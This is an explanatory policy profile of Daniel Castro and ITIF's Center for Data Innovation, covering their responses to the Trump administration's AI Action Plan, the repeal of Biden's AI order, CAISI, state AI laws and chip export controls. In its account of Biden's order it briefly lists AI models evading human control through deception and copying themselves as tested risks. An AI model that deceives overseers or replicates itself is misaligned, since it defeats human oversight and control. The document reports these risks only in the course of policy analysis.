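# Daniel Castro on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and deregulation

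## Who is Daniel Castro, and what changed in federal AI policy in 2025?

Daniel Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, D.C. He also founded and directs its Center for Data Innovation (the Center), which issues most of ITIF's statements on artificial intelligence. In 2025 the second Trump administration revoked President Joe Biden's main order on AI, published an AI Action Plan and tried to stop states from regulating AI. Castro and his colleagues responded publicly to these moves, mostly with approval.

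Castro was ITIF's vice president throughout 2025. ITIF (2025) announced his promotion on September 16. According to ITIF (2026), he took over on May 4, 2026, from Robert Atkinson, who had founded the organization twenty years earlier.

Castro came to AI policy from computer security. His ITIF biography, *Daniel Castro*, lists a master's degree in information security from Carnegie Mellon University and a job at the Government Accountability Office, the auditing arm of Congress, where he checked the security of federal agencies' computer systems. Since joining ITIF in 2007, he has written on privacy, internet governance, open data, deepfakes, intellectual property and technological competition with China. In 2015, President Obama's commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, appointed him to an advisory council on the department's data.

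### ITIF, its mission and its money

ITIF promotes policies to speed up innovation and raise productivity. It says in its statement of principles that innovation is "almost always a force for good" and that public policy should almost always err on the side of encouraging it. The Center applies the same premise to data and AI, looking for policies that capture the economic and social benefits of both.

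ITIF calls itself nonpartisan, and in the ordinary sense it is. It claims credit for policies that the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations adopted, and it publishes endorsements from members of Congress in both parties. It also publishes one from Michael Kratsios, a former US chief technology officer who co-wrote the AI Action Plan with two others in 2025. But ITIF has a strong position on whether government should restrain new technologies, and it tells readers that position in advance.

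ITIF gets its money from corporations, foundations and individuals. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, along with the chip companies Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm and TSMC. OpenAI is not listed. ITIF doesn't give amounts or specify the year, so readers cannot tell how much any company paid, or whether it paid in 2025. Some donors' interests also conflict. Disney, Universal Music and the Motion Picture Association are on the list, and copyright owners and AI developers want different rules for training data. But several donors stand to gain directly if Castro's side wins on state AI laws and limits on chip exports. In *Fragmented AI Laws Will Slow Federal IT Modernization in the US*, Castro (2025) urged Congress to put state AI laws on hold. The author note disclosed that ITIF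 has corporate supporters but did not name any.

Castro generally favors regulation that is "targeted and minimally invasive," as he put it in *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message* (2025). In *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy* (2026), he argued that regulation should target real harms such as AI-enabled fraud, and that states should keep the power to enforce generally applicable laws, which apply whether or not anyone uses AI. His colleague Hodan Omaar, the Center's senior policy manager, made the related claim in *A Moratorium on State AI Regulation Would Boost U.S. AI Competitiveness* that existing law is already flexible enough to govern AI.

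### What Biden's order required

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) on October 30, 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. Most of this order assigned tasks to agencies, with deadlines. Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for red-teaming, or deliberately attacking an AI system to find its flaws. He told the Department of Homeland Security to study whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Other tasks covered screening for companies that make synthetic DNA, labels for AI-generated content, and AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids.

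Section 4.2 went further and reached private companies. It applied to any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model." The order defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

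- making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, against a wide range of targets
- evading human control through deception

A developer could not escape the definition by adding safeguards to the product.

These companies had to give the government three kinds of information and keep it up to date. The first was their current and planned training activities, and how they protected them against intruders. The second was who held the model's weights, or trained parameters, and how securely. The third was the results of red-team tests and what the company had done about the problems it found. Until NIST published its testing guidance, a company had to hand over the results of any tests it had run on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual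 events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The section imposed a fairly narrow duty to disclose. It set no passing grade and gave officials no power to block a release.

A president needs statutory authority to impose even a reporting requirement on private firms. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives presidents authority over private industry for national defense. The Commerce Department already used the act to survey companies about the country's industrial base, and the AI reports became another such survey.

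Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. Running continuously at that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

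The Commerce Department first conducted a one-time mandatory survey of the developers it had identified (Covington & Burling, *Every Quarter on the Quarter*, Inside Government Contracts, 2024). On September 9, 2024, its export control bureau, BIS, proposed a regulation to make the reporting permanent (BIS, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024). Companies above the threshold would have to notify the bureau every quarter of their plans for the following six months and then answer its questions (Akin Gump, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*). The bureau had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

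### How much of it was finished

Agencies had already carried out much of the order by the time it was repealed. In January 2024, the Biden administration reported that they had completed every task with a 90-day deadline, including setting up the reporting duty (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order*, 2024). By the order's first anniversary, the administration counted more than one hundred completed actions, all on schedule (White House, *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration’s Landmark Executive*, 2024). These figures are the administration's own, but the Council on Foreign Relations reached much the same judgment in *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, concluding that the tasks were essentially complete and so the repeal "had little substantive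 impact."

The revocation ended the part of Biden's order that affected AI developers most directly, but it left the finished one-off tasks in place. A report that an agency has published stays published, and its guidance stands until someone replaces it. Biden had designed the duty to disclose, however, to continue for as long as companies trained large models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote at the time that the finished reports and recommendations would probably survive, while the proposed regulation and the requirement to submit safety test results stopped on January 20, 2025.

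Trump later adopted a voluntary measure similar to that duty. On June 2, 2026, he signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

### From the revocation to the Action Plan

Trump had promised during the campaign to revoke Executive Order 14110, and he did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with many other Biden orders. He left in place a days-old Biden order on energy and data centers for AI. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, attributed that choice to Trump's wish to see the industry grow.

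Three days later, on January 23, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." It gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan toward that goal. It also told them to start reviewing immediately everything agencies had done under Biden's order, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that goal. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The order did not mention the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created inside NIST to test AI models.

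The public consultation on the plan ran from February 6 to March 15, according to NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, which held it with the White House science office. The Center submitted a comment, one of more than 10,000 that the White House (2025) counted from companies, universities, state and local governments and private citizens.

The 180 days ran out on July 22, and the White House published America's AI Action Plan on July 23. Its authors were Kratsios, by then the director of the science office; David Sacks, Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto; and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also acting as national security adviser. The Plan contains more than 90 proposed actions, by the count in Woods Rogers' *Trump Administration Releases Action Plan and Executive Orders for “AI Dominance*. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that studies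 technology and security, set out its three parts:

- **Accelerate AI Innovation**, the longest, with 15 subsections. It covers deregulation, research, scientific data, the testing of AI systems, workers, and the use of AI by business and government.
- **Build American AI Infrastructure**, with eight. Its subjects are permits for data centers, the electricity grid, chip factories and cybersecurity.
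- **Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security**, with seven. This part combines selling American AI to allies with export controls, the government's limits on selling advanced chips and related technology abroad, here aimed mainly at China. It also covers national security tests of the most advanced models, and biosecurity.

The Plan is a list of proposals and changed no rules on its own, but the three executive orders that Trump signed the same day bind federal agencies, as IAPP's *AI in every home* pointed out. One sped up federal permits for data centers. It also revoked the Biden infrastructure order that Trump had left in place in January, as Akin Gump's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI* (2025) noted. A second, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," used federal purchasing rules against what the administration saw as ideological bias in language models. The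 third gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program for exporting American AI as a package of hardware, models and applications.

### Who spoke for the Center

Castro directs the Center, but much of what it published on federal AI strategy in 2025 came from Omaar. She signed its submission to the consultation (Omaar, 2025) on March 14 and its advice on the government's research plan, *Comments to the Office of Science and Technology Policy* (Omaar, 2025), in May. Both July statements, *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Meets the Moment* (Omaar) and *President Trump’s AI Executive Orders Will Advance US Goals* (Omaar, 2025), are also hers. The White House included the first in a press release of praise for the Plan, as reported in ITIF's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025).

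Castro spoke mainly on state laws. After the Senate voted down a proposed ten-year moratorium on states enforcing AI-specific laws, he gave the Center's response in ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025). In November the Center for Data Innovation promoted his answers to fifteen common questions about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. He also signed the next two statements on the subject, dated December 12, 2025 and March 20, 2026 in ITIF's *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message* (2025). But Omaar gave the Center's first statement supporting the moratorium, in May 2025. More recently a third colleague, Michelle Lopes Maldonado, has spoken for the Center on data centers' electricity costs, according to ITIF's *News Room*.

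In the March submission, Omaar cited Castro's papers on China strategy and on tracking AI incidents to support her recommendations. The submission therefore includes his ideas, although she wrote it and he did not sign it.

| Date | Subject | Speaker |
|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2025 | Submission on the planned AI Action Plan | Omaar |
| May 2025 | Support for the moratorium on state AI laws | Omaar |
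| May 2025 | Comments on the national AI research plan | Omaar |
| May 30, 2025 | Article for the moratorium, in Tech Policy Press | Castro |
| July 1, 2025 | Senate vote against the moratorium | Castro |
| July 2025 | The AI Action Plan | Omaar |
| July 2025 | The three executive orders | Omaar |
| November 25, 2025 | Fifteen answers on preemption | Castro |
| December 12, 2025 | Trump's order on state AI laws | Castro |
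| March 20, 2026 | White House proposals for a federal AI law | Castro |
| September 17, 2026 | House bill on data centers' electricity costs | Maldonado |

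## What did Castro say about ending Biden's AI order, and what did he want to keep?

The Center had welcomed the order that Trump revoked. On October 30, 2023, the day Biden signed it, Omaar, then a senior policy analyst, said in ITIF's *Executive Order on AI Steers the United States in the Right Direction* (2023) that the order "sets a clear course" and gave companies guidance they had long waited for. She approved of its provisions on watermarks, training data and red-teaming, and presented the United States to other countries as an emerging leader in governing AI.

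Omaar's doubts were mostly about implementation. The order called for standards on red-teaming, screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting AI-generated content, but researchers had not yet worked out how to do any of these well. She pointed out that companies had not adopted some solutions because they did not exist. She called the order's attention to AI adoption encouraging but wanted far more investment in it.

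Castro sounded less enthusiastic that day, telling POLITICO, "There's a huge gap between goals and reality throughout the EO," according to ITIF's *White House Offers a New Strategy for AI* (2023). The remark fits Omaar's complaint about standards that nobody yet knew how to write.

In the Center's March 2025 submission on the Action Plan, Omaar described Biden's order as "overwhelmingly focused on risk mitigation." She had already asked in 2023 for more on adoption, but this time she did not repeat her praise for the order's guidance on oversight.

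### What repeal meant for a company buying a model

In November 2024, after Trump won the election, Castro discussed the coming repeal with the Wall Street Journal. According to ITIF's paraphrase, he said ending the order could cut red tape and speed up product launches, but could also make things harder for businesses, which would have to investigate the safety of AI models themselves.

Suppose a regional bank wants to buy a large language model to answer customers' questions about loans. Under Biden's order, developers of the largest models had to report red-team results to a federal agency. The bank never saw those results, but it knew the agency had them. Davis Polk's *Trump administration signals support for domestic AI development* noted that the repeal ended this duty. Developers now have less paperwork, but the bank must ask the developer for test results, pay for its own tests, or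 accept the risk.

The gain and the loss from ending Biden's order were probably both modest. The order did not let officials hold up a release, so ending it saved developers reporting work but little time. The required reports dealt mainly with dangers such as weapons and software exploits. A bank worries more that its chatbot will quote the wrong interest rate or treat some applicants unfairly, and it had to check for those problems anyway. The bank could still ask the developer to follow any testing guidance NIST had finished, because the repeal left that guidance in place.

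No January 2025 statement by Castro on the revocation itself has been found. Omaar's submission two months later gave the Center's fullest account of what it wanted to keep.

### "Preserve but refocus"

The revocation left the AI Safety Institute, which had about 30 employees, in a weak position. The next day, Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) reported doubts about its future. Omaar asked the administration to "preserve but refocus" the institute. She wanted to preserve it because it developed safety standards and worked with other countries, even though it could not make law. She wanted it to shift its focus toward post-deployment evaluation, which measures how AI systems behave in real use. She granted that the institute's work on testing models before release had value, but said it had not given regulators what they needed to write good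 policy.

Omaar wanted tests for language models similar to NIST's tests of face recognition, which she had described in *The United States Should Seize the Global AI Stage in California* (Omaar, 2024). NIST has tested commercial face recognition algorithms since 2000. After the pandemic began, it checked how well they identified people wearing masks, and some algorithms that did well on uncovered faces did not do well on masked ones. Omaar wanted language models tested on, for example, how well they put complex health information into plain language.

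Omaar acknowledged that this would be harder. A face recognition system gives a confidence score for each match, and testers can check whether the match is right, but a health summary can mislead some readers even when it is accurate. So she also wanted the institute's 30 people to study how people understand and trust models' output, and to measure the models' energy use.

### What the proposal took from Castro

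The submission also proposed two national databases, one for AI incidents, in which something has gone wrong, and one for AI vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that someone could exploit. Omaar credited the idea to Castro, who had urged Congress in *Tracking AI Incidents and Vulnerabilities* (Castro, 2024) to give the institute both tasks.

Castro modeled the incident database on the government's tracking of problems with medical devices, drugs and cars. He wanted it to cover only incidents that caused tangible harm and to avoid duplicating systems that already worked. If an AI-enabled appliance injured someone, the report would still go to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which would record whether AI was the cause and add details of the system involved. The institute would standardize and combine these records across agencies so that officials could spot patterns that no single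 agency would see.

For vulnerabilities, Castro started from a program that has given software flaws standard names since 1999. NIST collects these flaws in a public database. Castro argued that weaknesses in AI models differ from ordinary software flaws, so the government should either expand the existing system or build a separate one. The bank in the example above could then look up a model's known weaknesses before buying it. These records would reduce, but not remove, the burden on businesses that Castro described to the Journal.

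ITIF (2024) also urged Congress in May 2024 to pass the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which would standardize the tracking of incidents. However, Castro's article did not specify which companies would have to report incidents or what would happen to a company that concealed a failure. The regulators he took as models can require manufacturers to report problems, but NIST has no such power, and companies have obvious reasons not to report embarrassing failures voluntarily.

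Omaar's other request in the submission was for free, open-source tools for testing and securing AI systems. She pointed to earlier government work on cybersecurity, including Malcolm, a tool for spotting suspicious network traffic, and SELinux, which the National Security Agency (NSA) developed to make operating systems more secure. She also wanted the institute to cooperate with other countries on the safety of open-source AI. In December 2024, the Center had worked on a joint statement on such cooperation with experts at a workshop in Beijing, hosted by Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Castro said in *Statement on Enhancing International Collaboration on Open-Source AI Safety* (2024) that countries compete to lead in AI, but "they do not need to compete on developing the foundations for AI safety." Omaar's submission repeats this point in nearly the same words.

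### Weak federal standards and California's SB 1047

Omaar also had a political argument for keeping the institute. If the federal government did not provide standards, she wrote, states would respond to AI risks with their own laws, and companies would have to meet conflicting requirements. Her example was SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. She objected that it would have regulated risk "based entirely on pre-deployment assessments" and required developers to predict a model's harms before they started training it.

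"Entirely" is too strong. SB 1047 also required developers to report safety incidents to California's attorney general within 72 hours, which is close to what Castro had proposed at the federal level. And the existence of a federal institute did not deter California's legislature from passing the bill. Omaar would presumably reply that the institute was producing the wrong kind of evidence. That may be right, but better evidence can also help a state write a law.

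### Harms that cannot wait for an incident report

Post-deployment evaluation and incident tracking depend on systems that people are already using. This works well when failures are common and fairly small, but badly when the first failure could be a catastrophe or when the developer has published the model's weights and cannot take them back. Sexton (2026) argued for mandatory vetting before release in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. He said that the government already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and that the most powerful AI models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

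Claude Mythos is a good example. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, its apparent ability to find vulnerabilities in the world's software alarmed officials enough that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in Wall Street executives. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of partners, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. A developer can find one dangerous ability and limit access because of it, even though, as Omaar argued in 2024, no test before release can fully anticipate the harm a model might do.

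The Center argues that a model's risk depends on how people use it. Someone could use a model's ability to summarize health information to spread misinformation about COVID, or its ability to summarize scientific papers to help with illegal activities. Omaar argued that nobody can tell in advance which of these uses is more likely or more harmful, so testers who try to list every use will waste much of their effort. They could instead use real incidents to decide what to look for.

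CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* independently supports this view. It found that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, and that many harmful incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems. Rules that select models by computing power, as Biden's reporting requirement did, miss those cases. CSET also considered incident tracking very valuable, but a record of past incidents cannot include the kind of disaster Sexton was worried about, which has not happened yet.

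The Center has the better argument on everyday harms such as wrongly denied insurance claims, but the case for testing before release is stronger for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Omaar did not ask the institute to stop such testing, but its small staff would have to drop something to take on large new tasks, and she did not say what.

### From AISI to CAISI

The administration kept the institute but renamed it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, complaining of "censorship and regulations," announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It stayed inside NIST and continued to evaluate AI systems' capabilities and risks. The Commerce Department called it industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, according to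 MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The AI Action Plan, published the next month, put CAISI in charge of evaluating the most advanced models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. CAISI later sought outside experts to help carry out the Plan, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

So CAISI was preserved, as the Center wanted, but not refocused. Its best-known work is still testing models before release. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine their models for risks involving cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traced this process back to the Biden administration.

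CAISI has also stayed small. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* put its full-time staff at 20 to 30, and Sexton put its budget at $15 million, which he considered too little to assess models systematically. CyberScoop reported that one of its directors was out after three months. GAAIA, a bill in Congress, would write CAISI into law and authorize $100 million a year for it, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

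### Federal testing in 2026

The alarm over Mythos also revived the idea of requiring developers to get permission. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested that companies should have to prove AI systems safe before release, as drug makers do. The Center opposed this. Vocolife's *AI Pre-Approval* summarizes its argument that government pre-approval would slow innovation without making models safer. It is unclear who at the Center wrote the piece.

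The White House later softened its position. On May 21, 2026, Trump refused to sign one version of an order, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. He signed another version on June 2, which created the voluntary review of up to 30 days before release. The NSA administers classified benchmarks for the review, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). Liu (2026) called it the first federal review framework for frontier (most advanced) models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but told reporters that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled."

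The new system does little for a bank that wants to buy a model, because the government classifies the test results and the bank still has to do its own checking. The bank may also have to wait longer for new capabilities, a risk that Hayes, Jolson and colleagues raised in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

No response from Castro to the order has turned up. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, responded the same day. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews praised the order for rejecting formal licensing but warned that voluntary cooperation could turn into an unofficial system of government control.

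Ten days later, on June 12, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that such reversals undermined AI safety and governance around the world.

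The letter went further than Biden's reporting requirement and came much closer to the pre-approval the Center had opposed that spring. Again, no response from Castro or the Center has turned up.

On September 29, Trump and leading AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Castro does not appear to have commented publicly on the accord either, and none of the posts listed on the Center for Data Innovation's blog between September 7 and December 2 is about it. But two weeks before the signing, a post on the blog called for "serious investment in security, testing, monitoring, and accountability" while opposing any slowdown in AI development.

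## What did Castro's Center support in the AI Action Plan, and where did it disagree?

In two July 2025 statements, Omaar supported the Plan and the three executive orders that Trump signed with it, and criticized neither the Plan nor the orders. The Center's disagreements appear in its March submission and in Castro's articles on China. The biggest is over chip export controls, which the Plan would tighten. Castro argues that broad controls help China build its own chip industry.

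No comment by Castro himself on the Plan has turned up. In March 2026 he praised the White House for "exactly the kind of AI agenda Congress should have been pursuing," but he was referring to a later set of recommendations for a federal AI law.

### Omaar's July statements

Omaar wrote that beating China would take a comprehensive effort, and she approved of the Plan's steps to build infrastructure, cut regulations that slow AI and promote exports. But she added that before Americans supported the effort, they would need to see improvements in their own lives. Her examples were cheaper energy, improvements in healthcare and public services, and quicker help after disasters.

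She therefore singled out two of the Plan's measures. In one, NIST would work with companies and researchers on AI standards for particular fields, such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. The other would create regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI tools with a regulator's cooperation. She wrote that the Plan's success would depend on whether these efforts grew and delivered results.

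Data centers make it hard to keep a promise of lower energy bills. The Plan calls for more power generation and an affordable grid, but it does not specify who should pay for the upgrades that data centers need. By November 2026, Castro wanted protections to ensure that operators "pay their fair share of electricity costs," as he wrote in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026).

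Omaar's statement on the executive orders attached no such condition. She expected faster data center construction to lower costs for American AI companies and strengthen the country's position abroad. With enough computing capacity at home, American negotiators could worry less about a domestic shortage and focus on reducing other countries' reliance on Chinese systems.

### How much of the submission reached the Plan

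Most of Omaar's March requests have some counterpart in the Plan, based on a comparison with AGORA's online copy (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The table leaves out her requests about the AI Safety Institute.

| Omaar's request | Result | Closest match in the Plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI adoption strategies for each sector | Adopted | Standards work in particular fields; regulatory sandboxes |
| A fully staffed National AI Initiative Office | Absent | A council of agencies' chief AI officers |
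| AI to modernize essential systems | Partly adopted | Pilots in public services; test sites for uses such as healthcare delivery |
| A bigger world market share for American AI | Adopted | Export packages of hardware, models and applications |
| Less emphasis on export controls; reciprocal market access | Absent | A call for "strong export controls" |
| Wider controls on chip components, with better enforcement | Partly adopted | Controls on parts of chipmaking equipment; more monitoring |
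| A National Data Foundation | Absent | Scientific datasets and secure access to federal data |
| Standard contract terms for federal AI purchases | Partly adopted | A shared purchasing "toolbox" for agencies |
| Economic partnerships with African countries | Absent | Exports to any country that joins "America's AI alliance" |
| Support for open-source AI | Adopted | More computing access for researchers; help for small businesses |

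Omaar and the White House agreed that slow adoption was a problem. She wanted adoption to be the cornerstone of the Plan, and the Plan says that slow uptake, especially in large organizations, now holds AI back more than any shortage of models or tools. She also wanted national challenges with ambitious goals, including one to put more robots in factories, but the Plan offers general investment in manufacturing technology and a meeting with industry about robotics supply chains. Castro was still asking for a national robotics strategy in November 2026.

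Omaar based her request for essential systems on the difference between discovering things and delivering them. AI can help find a new drug, but a hospital still has to get it to patients, and she thought AI could improve delivery even without new drugs. Her example was Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, used an AI model to decide how long to cover his nursing home care, and allegedly stopped paying too soon. She wanted the government to fund research on tools such as INVASE, which uses one neural network to pick out the patient details that may have driven a decision and another to check how well those details explain it. Such a tool might show that a model had ignored a broken ankle, but it couldn't make the insurer pay.

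The Plan's research sections deal mostly with using automated laboratories and scientific datasets to make discoveries. None of the Plan's recommended actions concerns disaster response, one of the systems Omaar named in both March and July.

Her most ambitious idea was the National Data Foundation, which would have paid for new datasets in fields such as healthcare, energy and manufacturing, cleaned up public data and helped companies share data without exposing private information. In line with her premise, the Plan calls high-quality data "a national strategic asset," but its proposals mainly cover scientific and federal data. In *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group much more critical of the Plan, also called its answers on training data "severely lacking."

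The overlap does not show that the Center influenced the Plan. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* that the Plan also "aligns closely" with the priorities R Street had submitted. Both groups wanted faster adoption and lighter regulation, and the White House had thousands of other comments to draw on.

### The order on "ideologically neutral" models

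Omaar had asked for voluntary contract terms to help small vendors sell to the government and to keep agencies from falling back on the European Union's model clauses. In July, Trump ordered mandatory contract terms with a different purpose. His order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), lets agencies buy only large language models that follow two principles. A model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. It must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

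The only ideology the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it defines broadly enough to cover concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. One of its examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers. A vendor that breaks the contract terms and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time must pay for the removal of its model. But the order also directs the White House budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

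Omaar welcomed this use of "the power of the purse" to encourage models that foster accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. R Street otherwise liked the Plan but called the Plan's similar provision on "top-down ideological bias" unnecessary regulation. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* that the government should not act "as a Ministry of AI Truth."

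Four months later, in *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong*, Castro made a similar objection to state laws, warning against letting states "hard-code their preferred ideology into AI systems." He thought Colorado's rules on fairness would push developers to censor anything controversial, and that conservative states might stop AI from discussing subjects they considered "woke." Either way, one state could decide how chatbots across the country talk about abortion or race.

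The Center's two positions may be consistent, because a purchasing rule differs from a mandate. If an agency turns down a model, the developer can still sell it to everyone else, but a state mandate binds companies even if the state never buys from them. Castro also accepts that states may regulate how schools and police use AI, so he could consistently accept federal agencies choosing what their own staff use.

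Omaar, however, praised the order for its effect on what companies develop. In her March submission, she had also called the government "a market shaper" as well as a consumer. If a developer retrains its main model to keep its federal contracts, its other users get the retrained model too. Castro objects to this kind of effect when a state causes it. A developer might avoid it by writing a separate system prompt for federal customers. The two positions would then be consistent, but the order would do little of what Omaar praised it for.

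The AI Action Plan also calls for NIST to delete references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, which private companies use as voluntary guidance. The purchasing argument does not cover this recommendation, and Omaar's July statements did not mention it.

### Castro's case against broad chip controls

Castro set out his main argument in February 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that it could build strong models despite American restrictions. Castro, in *Reevaluating US AI Strategy Against China*, wrote that the policy rested on three doubtful assumptions:

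- **Superintelligence is near.** Castro replied that even the most advanced models lacked an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning skills and complex planning.
- **The first country to build it will gain a lasting military lead.** Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had argued that AI can help build smarter AI, so a temporary lead could become durable. Castro agreed that AI speeds up coding but found a persistent military advantage "much more far-fetched." He called the singularity, a runaway cycle of self-improvement, a popular science fiction plot device.
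- **The United States can keep it from the Chinese government.** Castro thought Chinese spies might steal the technology, or that the next breakthrough might not depend on the same chips. Because AI has both civilian and military uses, he considered it nearly impossible to keep from China's military.

Castro also warned that every time a Chinese AI company buys from a Chinese chipmaker, an American chipmaker loses a sale and its Chinese competitor gets money to improve. He feared that if Chinese models came to run on different chip designs, American chipmakers could miss the next wave of AI.

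Castro would still have kept targeted controls, "even if these restrictions act more as hurdles than roadblocks," but made market share the priority. He also wanted the United States to shut out Chinese AI services until China opened its market, because China blocks ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI. He based this demand on fairness. He considered DeepSeek's security and censorship problems manageable, since companies can run its open models on their own computers and retrain them. But a ban on DeepSeek's service would not remove the copies of its models that Americans had already downloaded.

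Castro (2026) returned to the subject on June 10 in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, this time without mentioning superintelligence. A recent report had found hundreds of cases in which Chinese military entities tried to get advanced Nvidia chips, and many policymakers wanted tighter controls. Castro said they should first ask whether the controls were working. Five years earlier, Nvidia had dominated China's AI chip market, and Chinese developers had built their software around its programming platform. Now Huawei was gaining customers and improving its chips, and its executives openly acknowledged that American policy had played a part. Castro conceded that the controls had delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to use worse technology, but wrote that "delays are not the same as strategic success."

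ITIF's donors are divided on this question: Nvidia would gain from looser controls, while Anthropic's CEO has lobbied for them to stay.

### The Plan's stricter line, and the submission's two answers

The AI Action Plan calls for denying adversaries advanced chips because these enable "novel military capabilities." It proposes using location features on the chips to check that none are in countries of concern, and monitoring buyers more closely where the risk of smuggling is high. It also proposes new controls on components of chipmaking machines. If allies don't adopt matching controls, the United States could impose tariffs or use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to certain foreign goods made with American technology.

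The administration was less consistent in practice. In July 2025, the month it released the Plan, it allowed Nvidia and AMD to start selling chips they had developed for China, months after restricting them, according to Business Ghana's *Trump's AI Action Plan aims to block chip exports to China*.

In her March submission, Omaar repeated Castro's sentence about hurdles word for word and said the controls did not meaningfully slow China. She said this was partly because AI progress now depended more on inference, or running models, which works well on older or less powerful chips. Yet in the same section she urged the Commerce Department to tighten the controls, cover components such as high-bandwidth memory, and apply them to anything made with American intellectual property, anywhere in the world.

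Omaar wanted the wider controls partly to stop China from stockpiling hardware. She did not propose selling China finished chips while withholding the means to make its own, though one could defend that policy on the grounds that it would keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia and slow down Huawei. Castro's main objection would also apply to the wider controls, since a country that cannot buy memory or machinery has a strong reason to learn to make them. On this point the Plan is closer to the end of Omaar's section than to Castro's article.

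### Superintelligence after 2025

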